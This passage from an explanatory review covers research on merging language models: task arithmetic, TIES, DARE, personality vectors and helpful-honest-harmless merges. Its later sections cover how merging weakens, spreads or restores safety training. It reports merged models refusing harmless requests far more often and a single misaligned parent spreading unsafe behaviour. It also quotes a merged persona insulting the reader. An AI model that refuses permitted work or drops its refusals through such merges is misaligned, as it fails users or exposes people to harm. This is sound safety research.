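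Changes of unequal size interfere even when the models don't oppose each other. On weight 3 in the table, the cautious model made a change of 5 and the blunt model a negligible one of −1, yet the plain average more than halves the cautious model's change. If one task vector is larger overall, it will pull the merge towards its own model on nearly every weight. Methods that settle conflicts by size strengthen this effect. In the version of TIES that *SimMerge* (2026) describes for two models, the larger entry replaces the smaller wherever their signs differ.

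But the size of a change reflects the kind of training as well as how much the change matters. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually moves weights by no more than 0.002, while continued pre-training, which uses large amounts of further text, quickly produced changes of around 0.03. If the shop's cautious model had gone through continued pre-training and the blunt one hadn't, a plain average would lean heavily towards caution, although nobody had decided that caution should count for more. Agents that add up their utilities without agreeing on a common scale have the same problem.

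Two models can also move so far during training that the straight line between their weights leaves the low-loss region. DARE stopped working altogether on the large weight changes from continued pre-training. Those changes were not redundant enough to discard most of the task vector, so methods that depend on that redundancy can't fix the merge.

### Close together and still incompatible

Keeping the parents close to the base doesn't guarantee a good result. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *x* and *y*, both 0 in the base. It scores *x* − 2*y* on task A and *y* − 2*x* on task B. The expert for task A raises *x* to 1, which gains 1 on task A and loses 2 on task B. The expert for task B raises *y* to 1, with the reverse effect. Adding their changes gives a score of −1 on both tasks,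 and averaging them gives −0.5. The base scores 0 on both, so the merged model is worse than the base on both tasks.

The two experts changed different parameters, so their changes had no opposing signs, and the changes were equally large. The example works however small the steps are. The failure comes entirely from the side effects of each expert's training on the other's task. A merged agent that maximised a weighted sum of its parents' utilities would never make such a choice.

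In general, the effect of a merge on a task is the effect of A's change alone, plus the effect of B's change alone, plus an interaction between the two. In the counterexample the interaction is zero, so an engineer who wanted to predict the result would need to test the cautious model on the blunt model's job, and vice versa, before examining how the weights combine.

Ji and colleagues then measured how often a merge of two nearby experts improves performance on both tasks. They made 5,000 copies of a model with random changes, tested each on seven tasks such as maths, programming and story ordering, and used the high-scoring copies as experts. They did this five times for each of six models and merged experts for all 21 pairs of tasks. For the five larger models, averaging the best expert for each task beat the base model on both tasks in only 26.9% of cases, compared with 46.3% for TIES.

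The paper's own selection procedure worked in 53.1% of cases. It tests every candidate on both tasks, gives priority to pairs whose changes overlap less, tries several merge coefficients, and returns the base model if no merge improves both scores. Most of the benefit came from the testing, since the procedure still worked in 49.1% of cases without the preference for low overlap. Picking a single copy that happened to be good at both tasks, without merging, worked in 49.7% of cases.

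Their figures also show that a higher mean can hide a loss on one of the two scores. Plain averaging of the best experts raised the mean of the two scores by 0.36 percentage points, but the worse of the two changes was, on average, a fall of 0.33 points. The success rates may not carry over to ordinary merges, because random changes are a poor substitute for fine-tuning, which pushes many weights towards one goal. Ordinary merges surely still require checking each parent's contribution separately.

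### Training models so that they can merge

*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of one parent taking over. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3 7B, each on 10,000 examples of a single kind, then merged the copies linearly with varying coefficients. When they merged a maths expert and a code expert built on the Qwen model, raising the code expert's share improved programming but cut accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, from about 85% to below 50%. No ratio in between matched the maths expert at maths and the code expert at programming.

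The fall looks less dramatic next to the score of the code expert alone, which was only 53.85% on the maths test and varied a lot from run to run. Much of the decline therefore came from the merged model becoming more like its worse parent, and it's hard to tell whether it ever did worse than both. Careful tuning of the coefficients also avoided most of the damage. A linear merge of maths, code and instruction-following experts, with coefficients chosen by search, scored 83.10% on maths, against 84.40% for the maths expert alone.

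The second experiment tested a habit instead of a skill, which brings it nearer to values. A "thinking" expert writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a "non-thinking" expert answers briefly and directly. Kim and colleagues wanted a merged model that would do either on request, so they prompted it for each mode and measured the length of its answers. When they changed the coefficients, the two lengths rose or fell together. A merge weighted towards the thinking expert gave long answers even when the prompt asked for short ones, and a merge weighted towards the non-thinking expert was brief even when the prompt asked for reasoning. At one ratio the Qwen model's answers became excessively long.

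They then changed the training so that each parent got 70% of its examples from its own speciality and 30% from the other. With these parents, the merged model's responses stayed short in one mode and long in the other at every merging ratio shown, and the merged maths and code model performed well over a wide range of ratios.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to distance. They think experts trained on one thing drift into separate regions of the landscape, and a shared portion of training examples keeps them near each other. The accuracy drops they found along the line between experts fit this view. The result for the two modes has a simpler explanation, though. One model was trained only on long answers and the other only on short ones, so neither was trained to choose the length based on the prompt. The 70/30 branches were trained on both kinds of answer, so each could learn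 to do this before the merge. The experiment changed the distance between the models and the mix of answers they were trained on at the same time, so it can't separate these explanations.

If the problem is how far the models have moved from the base model, two assistants with opposed values might merge well as long as neither had moved far. But staying close to the base won't help if the problem is that the merged model never learned when to use each behavior. For example, if a sales assistant that always pushes were merged with a protective assistant that always warns, the merged model would have no learned rule for when to do which, and the behavior of whichever assistant had the larger coefficient would probably dominate.

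The full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats the process in rounds. In each round, Kim and colleagues train the branches, test many merges, make the best merge the starting point for the next round and adjust each branch's mix of examples. This gave the best average over maths, code and instruction following on both base models, though it scored 82.40% on MATH-500, slightly below the tuned linear merge. They conclude that whether models merge well depends on the models as much as on the merging method. It therefore makes sense to plan for a merge during training, which isn't possible with models that other people have already trained.

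### Merging models that nobody trained to merge

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, downloaded twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The fine-tunes had purposes ranging from finance and home automation to theorem proving. The study merged random groups of two to twelve and tested the results on sixteen standard benchmarks. It used six merging methods: task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock (which moves part of the way from the base towards the average of the fine-tunes), and three that rework the main directions within each layer's changes.

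Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. Its merges of two models beat the base about half the time, merges of four did so in 88% of cases, and merges of six or more always did. The gains were generally under 1%, even though only a quarter of the fine-tunes beat their base on their own. For three of the four bases, merges of four or more models also beat the best single fine-tune on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, even a merge of all twelve did worse than the best single fine-tune. TIES stayed close to the base's performance, and two of the more elaborate methods did worse the more models they combined. One of them, Iso-C, lost more than 5% on average with all twelve.

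Task arithmetic succeeded because the merged model barely moved from the base model. By default, the software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, so the method was in effect plain averaging. The task vectors were also nearly perpendicular to one another, with some pairs slightly opposed, so they largely cancelled out. The average of twelve perpendicular changes of equal length is only about 0.29 times as long as each change. Even nearly doubling the overall coefficient made little difference. When Hitit and colleagues turned the division off, the changes accumulated, and accuracy dropped quickly as the coefficient rose. They suspect that TIES is fragile for a similar reason, because trimming and choosing signs prevent the cancellation that protects a plain average.

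This suggests that averaging many unrelated fine-tunes may dilute the values trained into each and bring back the behaviour of the base model. A company that averaged a dozen assistants with strong and different personas might get something close to the model it started with. A tester who compared the merged model only with those assistants would find behaviour that none of them showed, and would have to test the base model as well to recognise its source.

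Hitit and colleagues blame the disappointing results of the more elaborate methods on the random mixture of models. In a separate test, they combined three maths and three medical fine-tunes of the same Qwen model. Under most methods, merging all six did about as well on each subject as merging only the three models trained on it. This seems to contradict the steep trade-off between maths and code that Kim and colleagues found, but they deliberately trained narrow experts and gave one of them most of the influence, whereas Hitit and colleagues gave all their models equal coefficients.

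Some of the downloaded models had opposed values. Developers had tuned one of the twelve fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 3B for safety, and someone had removed another's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hitit and colleagues merged all twelve, but none of their sixteen benchmarks measures refusal, so the accuracy scores don't show whether the merged model refused like the first, complied like the second, or reverted to the base model's behavior.

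## Experiments that merge personalities and preferences

Accuracy benchmarks can't measure what happens to the parent models' priorities, so some researchers have merged models trained for different preferences, personalities or standards of conduct and measured those qualities directly. Most chose qualities that can coexist in a single answer, whereas the shop's sales and protective assistants give opposite advice.

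### Soups of competing rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward. The scorer is often another network, called a reward model, that learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. If people disagree about what makes an answer good, a developer can train on several rewards combined in fixed proportions, but changing the proportions requires a new training run. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed training one model per reward from a shared starting point and then averaging the models' weights. The developer can then change the balance between rewards by adjusting only the merge coefficients.

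For merging to work, the merged model has to score at least the weighted average of its parents' scores on each reward. If the parents score 8 and 2 on a reward, an equal merge has to score at least 5. The merged models should also be about as good as models trained directly on mixed rewards.

Rame and colleagues tested both conditions on LLaMA-7B, an early open model. They trained one copy to write news summaries that a reward model rated as complete, and another to write summaries that a second reward model rated as factually accurate. On a plot of the two rewards, the merged models scored above the straight line joining the two parents. Varying the merging coefficient gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a new model for each mix of the two rewards.

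A model that wrote half its summaries like one parent and half like the other would score exactly on the line, so a score above it is some evidence of real blending.

The experiment closest to the shop's blunt and cautious models trained a simulated humanoid to walk. One version earned reward only for speed, while the other also received a penalty for forceful movements. Merging them produced walkers that balanced speed against restraint, though training directly with half the penalty did slightly better. In an image task, training a model to locate small objects made it worse at locating large ones, and merging the specialists in equal parts roughly restored the starting model's performance. The merges of many unrelated fine-tunes similarly stayed close to their base model.

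Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, chose preferences that conflict more openly. They trained six copies of Tulu-7B, a fine-tune of LLaMA, for preferences that form three opposed pairs:

- answers that a schoolchild could follow, or that only a PhD student could
- concise answers, or exhaustive ones
- a friendly tone, or an unfriendly one

They then merged one model from each pair, which gives eight combinations. They never merged the friendly model with the unfriendly one.

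The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences and prompted with the desired ones. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53% of comparisons, while human judges preferred the single model in 56%. I trust the human judges more because GPT-4 also supplied the preference judgements used in training.

The scoring also hid some losses, because a model won a comparison if it did better on more preferences than it did worse on. A merged model could lose one of its three preferences entirely and still win. Merging clearly required less training. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, they trained only two new models for merging but had to retrain the competitor on 16 combinations.

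### Five personality traits in one model

Psychologists commonly describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for the high and low ends of each trait, using 10,000 dialogues each time. They then subtracted the original model's weights from those of each of the ten fine-tuned models to get task vectors, which they call personality vectors.

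They scored personality in two ways. First, each model was told to imagine being a real person and answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each trait. Ten people rated a sample of 400 answers, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Second, each model introduced itself in 300 words, and a word-counting program measured features associated with each trait, such as positive emotion for extraversion.

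Sun and colleagues varied the merge coefficient of a single vector from 0.1 to 2.0, and the coefficient's correlation with the questionnaire score for that vector's trait was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Coefficients above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond its level in the fine-tuned model. With the low-agreeableness vector at 1.0, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it achieve its goal. At 2.0, it wrote that it would use the reader and then "discard you like the trash you are".

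Control over the traits weakened when the researchers merged five vectors, one for each trait. They built 32 combinations at each of four coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4, using the same coefficient for all five vectors. The table shows the average correlation between a trait's intended and measured strength.

| Method | Questionnaire | Word features |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.575 | 0.180 |
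| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 |
| Describing the personality in the prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 |

The ten vectors overlap considerably, probably because every fine-tuned model also learned the general style of the training dialogues. Sun and colleagues think this overlap causes interference, which would explain why DARE's random thinning helped. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DARE raised the questionnaire correlation for task arithmetic from 0.548 to 0.613, while prompting reached 0.883.

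Part of the correlation's fall from 0.9 may come from the experiment's design. The single-vector tests used coefficients up to 2.0, but the five-vector tests stopped at 0.4. The traits change less over a narrower range, so random variation in the answers lowers the correlation even if the vectors don't interfere. A fair comparison would test single vectors over the same range.

The researchers kept the coefficients low because the merged models became worse at following instructions once the five coefficients added up to more than 2.0. A single vector with a coefficient of 2.0 caused no noticeable drop. All the parent models could follow instructions, so merging damaged an ability they shared.

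Merging also preserved some traits better than others. Under plain task arithmetic, the correlation was 0.694 for conscientiousness and only 0.420 for neuroticism. Rewarded soups gave smoother results, but it's hard to say whether this was because the goals were easier or because the training was different. Sun and colleagues trained on example dialogues instead of rewards, and *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how reinforcement learning affects merging.

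### Opposite traits remain untested

The paper's formula lists all ten vectors, but its 32 combinations match the number of ways to choose one end of each of five traits, which implies that Sun and colleagues never merged the high and low ends of the same trait. Their results therefore don't show whether merging a sociable model with a withdrawn one would produce a model that is moderately sociable, behaves like one of the two, or alternates between them. They also used equal coefficients, so they didn't test what happens when one trait is much stronger than the others.

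Merging two fine-tunes from opposite ends of sociability probably wouldn't restore the original model, because their vectors point partly in the same direction and so wouldn't fully cancel. The vectors all have cosine similarities above 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Averaging two equally long vectors with a similarity of 0.3 gives a vector about 0.8 times as long as either. Even if the differences in sociability cancelled, much of what the two fine-tunes had in common would remain.

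A subtraction experiment also suggests that the vectors encode more than their traits. If they encoded only the traits, subtracting a low-agreeableness vector should make the model more agreeable. The paper's text reports that subtracting vectors for the low end of each trait raised the scores, but its table shows that scores fell on all five traits. Agreeableness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 3.60. Some answers contained disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, and Sun and colleagues suggest that subtraction had removed general conversational ability along with the trait.

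The researchers came closest to merging opposed personalities when they added a high-extraversion vector to a model trained to play historical and fictional characters. Before the change, the model's Beethoven was shy and scored 2.4 on extraversion. Afterward he scored 3.9, denied being shy and called himself a genius. The model still played Beethoven, but one of his traits had largely reversed. However, the extraversion vector had a coefficient of 1.4 and the character vector only 0.6, so this doesn't test what would happen if the two were weighted equally.

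### Gradual ability and a sudden habit

In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) merged two 671-billion-parameter models that derive from the same base model but have conflicting habits. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 doesn't produce a marked reasoning section. The researchers blended the two in many proportions, and every merge produced a working model.

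Ability, measured by competition maths problems and general chat questions, tended to rise gradually with R1's share, but the reasoning habit changed abruptly. The researchers started every answer with the marker that opens a reasoning section, then counted how often the model wrote the closing marker. Models usually closed the section if their R1 share was 0.504 or more, and generally didn't if it was smaller. Answer length also rose steeply around an equal mix.

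Klagges and colleagues don't explain the jump, but simple arithmetic shows how a gradual change in weights could cause one. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it is choosing between the closing marker and one alternative, and *d* is the marker's score minus the alternative's. The probability of the marker is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

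Suppose *d* is −20 in V3 and +20 in R1, so each parent's choice is almost certain, and that merging moves *d* in a straight line between them. The probability is then about 2% at an R1 share of 0.40, 12% at 0.45, 50% at 0.50, 88% at 0.55 and 98% at 0.60. Nearly all the change happens in the middle fifth of the range. If the model always picks the highest-scoring word, the change happens at a single point, much as the idealised merged agent switched options when one party's weight passed a threshold.

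The measured jump seems sharper than this curve, and feedback could explain the difference. Each word a model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. A slight lean towards R1's style in the first sentence makes that style more likely in the second, and the lean can grow over a long answer.

The same arithmetic predicts a more gradual change when the parents are less certain. For the shop's two assistants, whose rates are 90 and 10 in 100, raising the sales assistant's share from 0.45 to 0.55 would raise the merged rate only from about 45 to 55. On this simple model, the firmest commitments are the most likely to flip suddenly. Nobody has tested that prediction on values, and the analogy could fail because closing a reasoning section is a formatting habit.

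The threshold was also close to the plain average. An engineer who tested a merge at 0.50 and released it at 0.51 could ship a model with a different habit and see little sign of the change in the ability scores.

The choice of which parts to merge matters as well as the coefficient. Both parents contain many small sub-networks, called routed experts, and activate only a few for each word. Klagges and colleagues released a model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, that takes all its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It reasoned about as well as R1 with roughly 40% less output. Choosing which parts to merge thus separated R1's reasoning ability from its long answers.

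### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers often want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless at once. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked whether it is better to train one model on examples of all three qualities or to train separate models and merge them. They used ten sets of preference data to train versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for one or two of the qualities at a time. They then compared thirteen ways of merging these models with three ways of mixing the data.

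They concluded that merging is a good alternative, and their own merging method, RESM, ranked first on both base models. But only four of the thirteen merging methods beat the best data mixture on each base model, and only two beat it on both. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3. Higher is better in every column. The last column averages the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness gain is calculated from the mean of the two columns just before the last one.

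| Llama-3 version | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | |
| Best data mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16% |
| Plain average | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 | 7.39% |
| TIES | 58.78 | 54.33 | 89.13 | 29.07 | 0.49% |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% |

RESM leads mostly because it made the model far less likely to refuse harmless requests. The model's score on the safety test fell slightly, so calling the combined result a 35% gain in harmlessness is misleading. A developer who cared most about helpfulness and safety would have reason to prefer the data mixture, which did better on both.

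Yang and colleagues report that training for either honesty or harmlessness weakens the other. In the separate scores, though, honesty training raised the safety score on both base models, from 78.07 to 83.98 on Mistral. Overall harmlessness fell because needless refusals increased.

On Mistral, all thirteen merges scored lower on honesty than the original model, which scored 62.17. The five parents scored between 50.60 and 65.20, with a mean of 59.35, and the merge that simply averaged them scored 60.60. That merge was therefore slightly more honest than its average parent but less honest than the original model, so whether it drifted depends on which of the two it is meant to match.

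### What questionnaires and style measures can show about goals

Honesty in that comparison means not making up facts, and a model could avoid making up facts while pursuing almost any goal. Personality scores are similarly limited because they don't show that a model will act in line with how it presents itself. They are still an easy way to detect that a merge has changed that presentation, and GPT-4o's agreement with human raters suggests that readers would notice the same change.

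Even as measures of self-presentation, the two kinds of score can rank the methods differently. Describing a personality in the prompt controlled the questionnaire answers much better than any merge did, but task arithmetic with DARE did slightly better than prompting on word features.

Sun and colleagues also compared the internal activity of the fine-tuned models with that of the original model prompted to play the same personality. The two were very similar on the questionnaire. They take this to mean that the vectors bring out traits the original model could already express. If so, a high score may show that the model plays a role well in an interview, but not whether it would keep to the role when a task rewards dropping it.

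One example shows how a trait can change while the stated goal stays the same. Asked whether he makes plans and follows through, the model's Voldemort first boasted of meticulous plans and said he would not rest until he achieved his goals. After a merge with the low-conscientiousness vector, he said that plans were for the weak and only the outcome mattered. The questionnaire is designed to detect this change in attitude to planning, but it does not measure his determination to get what he wants, which is as strong in the second answer as in the first.

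A merged shop assistant could likewise score as high on agreeableness as its protective parent while selling as hard as the other one.

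## Experiments that merge safety training

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are easy to count, so researchers can check fairly directly whether a merge has weakened this training. Hammoud and colleagues gave an early warning in 2024 with *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, but later papers disagree about what it found. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, cite it as showing that common merging methods can produce a badly misaligned model even when every parent model is safe. Their next sentence gives a different finding, that a single misaligned parent can dominate the result. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, cite it only for the claim about a misaligned parent, which matches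 the subtitle. The 2024 paper shows misalignment spreading from a bad parent into the merged model, and isn't evidence that safe parents become unsafe when combined.

Testing the parent models is not enough to certify a merged model, because parents that each pass safety tests can merge into an unsafe one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that researchers have deliberately built such parents. Safe parents can also produce a safe merge. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), researchers merged every pair from five task-specific versions of Llama 2 and gave the ten merged models harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. On average, the merged models complied with almost none. This was an easy test, since the original Llama 2 models complied with none of these requests either.

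### Refusing harm and grading it

Even when both parents have had safety training, they may have learned to respond differently to a harmful prompt. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small model with about a billion parameters. They used the CARES dataset to train one copy to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the WildJailbreak dataset to train the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They then merged the two models in four ways, weighting them equally each time, and ran three tests on each merged model.

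| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges refused attacks nearly as often as the refusing model, but they lost most or all of the ability to grade prompts. A compromise would have refused about 44% of attacks and graded about 39% of prompts correctly. The merges also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. A tester who measured only refusals of attacks would have judged all four merges successful.

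Choudhary and colleagues call the two skills complementary, but the models' responses to a harmful prompt are hard to combine, because one model grades the prompt and the other declines to engage with it. The grading model even refused far fewer attacks than the original Gemma did. The pair resembles the shop's sales and protective assistants, whose goals can't both be met in one answer.

The scores don't quite support the paper's conclusion that merging can make a model lose its ability to recognise degrees of harm. If the four possible grades are equally common, random guessing should get about a quarter right, so a score below 1% suggests that the merged model was hardly giving grades at all. The original Gemma also scored almost zero, presumably because it had never learned the format. A merged model might still distinguish mild from severe harm internally but refuse to grade it. Either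 way, a company that relies on the grades would no longer get them.

### Was refusal simply the larger change?

The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so fine-tuning hadn't moved the two models' weights in opposite directions overall. But the refusing model's vector was four to five times as long in every layer. If one vector is 4.5 times as long as another perpendicular to it, it accounts for about 95% of the squared length of their average. Methods that settle conflicts by size favour the longer vector further, and TIES chose the refusing model's sign in 73.5% of the cases where the two models' signs conflicted. The researchers applied SLERP to the full weights, so it gave almost the same result as plain averaging.

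Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the difference in length came partly from the amount of training data. The refusing model had been trained on almost 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. They retrained the refusing model on a matched sample of 9,000 and repeated the merges. The retrained model had about 40 times fewer weight changes larger than 0.002, so if the size of the changes alone had suppressed the grading, it should have recovered.

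In three of the four merges it did not. Accuracy fell slightly under plain averaging, from 12.7% to 10.5%, and stayed below 1% under TIES. But refusal weakened, from 81.1% to 58.8% under plain averaging and from 82.2% to 69.2% under TIES. Part of the fall could be explained by the retrained model refusing fewer attacks even before the merge, 77.0% instead of 88.0%.

The merge that used DARE with TIES changed the most. Its grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, while its refusal rate fell from 85.3% to 29.2%. Choudhary and colleagues read this reversal as support for their theory that size decides which behaviour survives. But the new merge may have lost most of the refusal training and kept a little of the grading training without the two competing. It refused attacks and answered harmless requests at almost exactly the same rates as the original Gemma, which were 28.7% and 92.9%.

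The rerun therefore gives the theory only partial support. Choudhary and colleagues say the cleaner experiment would scale the original two models' task vectors to equal length before merging. Another useful control would be to merge the grading model with the original Gemma. An equal average halves the grading model's changes whatever the other parent contains, and that alone might stop the merged model from giving grades. The paper's results don't include this control, so we can't tell from them whether the other parent's changes overrode the grading skill or halving alone removed it.

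### Surviving parts that no longer do the job

The researchers also looked for the damage inside the network. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and this Gemma model has 104. For each model, the researchers searched for the smallest set of heads that kept performance within 3% of normal when they replaced each remaining head's output with its average. The set for grading had 76 heads and the set for refusal had 63, with 46 in common.

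After plain averaging, 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusing model had needed were still necessary, compared with 13 of the 30 that only the grading model had needed. This fits the idea that merging selectively destroys the mechanism for grading, but SLERP kept 20 of those 30 grading heads, even though its weights and test scores were almost identical to those of the plain average. A seven-head difference between two nearly identical models suggests that the search for necessary heads is noisy, and the researchers ran it only once per model. They warn that the set of heads it picks is just one valid solution.

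The number of heads that survived a merge was a poor predictor of what the merged model could do. Every merge kept between 49% and 65% of the heads needed for grading, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. DARE with TIES kept only 5 of the 17 refusal-only heads but refused more attacks than any other merge.

These results all come from one small model, one pair of skills and equal merge coefficients. A smaller coefficient for the refusing model might have preserved more of the grading, but Choudhary and colleagues didn't try other coefficients.

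### Diluting safety training with the base model

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained bases in many proportions to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, instruction tuning raised the average gap between Gemma-3-12B's confidence and its accuracy from 0.02 to 0.53. Merging some of the base model back in reduced the overconfidence, and the merged model was often more accurate than either parent.

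To see how this affected safety, they scored the merges on ToxiGen, a hate speech test where a higher score is safer. They also tested how well Gemma followed instructions such as "write at least 400 words".

| Share of instruction-tuned model | Gemma, safety score | Gemma, following instructions | Gemma, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B, safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 60.3 |
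| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 58.5 |
| 60% | 45.9 | 48.2 | 43.8 | 58.2 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 58.0 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 82.8 |

When the base model was given a tenth of the weight, Gemma's safety score fell by 28 points, about two thirds of the gap between its two parents, while its instruction-following score fell by less than one point. With the same weights, Qwen's safety score fell by the full gap between its parents. An engineer who tested a 90% merge only for usefulness would find a slightly better model and see no sign of the drop in safety.

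DeepSeek's reasoning habit switched near an equal mix, but most of the drop in these safety scores came between the 90% and 100% mixes, a range in which Hu and colleagues tested no merges. An engineer evidently can't use results for one habit to predict the mix at which another will weaken. Gemma's results between 0% and 50% show little, because its score barely moves there and may already be as low as the test can measure. Hu and colleagues recommend an equal mix as a reasonable default for accuracy and calibration, but at that mix Gemma's safety score is the same as the base model's.

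They also claim that no merged model was less safe than the base. Their table contradicts this for Qwen, whose nine merges all scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points below the base, though differences this small could be noise. They argue more generally that any merge between a base model and an instruction-tuned one must be at least as safe as the base, but averaging weights doesn't guarantee that. In small models worked out on paper, a merge can do worse than its starting point on both of its parents' tasks.

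Hu and colleagues also offer the reassurance that the merges didn't reveal much more hazardous knowledge than the base model, with scores within about three points of it. But that test measures what a model knows, and safety training mostly affects what it will say. They caution that anyone using such a merge should first test its safety thoroughly.

### Repairing a model layer by layer

Merging can also restore safety. Fine-tuning on harmless material often weakens a model's refusals, and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) proposes averaging the fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. This is the same kind of dilution that made Gemma less safe, but here the earlier version is the safer one.

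*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) argues that merging every layer loses more of the new skill than necessary. Its method handles each layer separately and changes only those where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. It needs a second model, trained on up to 2,500 examples of harmful prompts with safe answers.

To judge a layer, the method subtracts the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version. The difference, *V*, records how alignment training changed that layer. The method then projects the change from fine-tuning, *F*, onto the directions in *V*, which leaves the part of *F* that lies along them. The cosine similarity between *F* and this projection is the layer's score. If the score is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces *F* with

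*a* × *F* + (1 − *a*) × *S*

where *S* is the corresponding change in the safety-trained model and *a* is the share that the fine-tuned model keeps. Layers above the threshold keep their fine-tuning unchanged.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on school maths and then applied the repair. The table shows each model's accuracy at maths and how often it gave answers that a classifier judged harmful on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

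| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, repaired | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Three of the repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals, so the method both undid the damage and added extra safety training from the second parent. Choosing layers by the direction of their changes worked much better than choosing them by the size of those changes. With a size-based rule, the repaired Llama-3.1 lost nearly half its maths accuracy and still gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time.

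The claim that SafeMERGE consistently outperforms other defences needs some qualification. On Llama-2, RESTA, which subtracts the weight changes of a deliberately unsafe model, matched or beat SafeMERGE on all four safety scores. After fine-tuning on medical questions, it gave 5.8% harmful answers on DirectHarm, against 8.1% for SafeMERGE. But RESTA cut accuracy on the medical questions from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to the original model's 55.2%. Song and Zheng describe the same trade-off more generally, saying that aggressive subtraction often harms performance, while cautious merging may leave safety problems in place.

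Tuning and testing also partly overlap, because the paper illustrates its best threshold for Qwen-2 with scores on DirectHarm, one of its two headline safety tests. The other test, HexPhi, is a better check, and on it the repaired Qwen-2 maths model's share of harmful answers fell from 16.8% to 7.5%. A second classifier showed similar trends. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks, and their main results don't count needless refusals, the harm a safety-trained parent would be most likely to cause.

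### Building safety into the merge

AlignMerge, the method that Roy and colleagues propose, tries to prevent the damage during the merge instead of repairing it afterwards. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, it looks for the change in weights that gives the lowest total of three penalties:

total = distance from the parents + *p* × movement in safety-sensitive directions + *q* × shortfall in alignment

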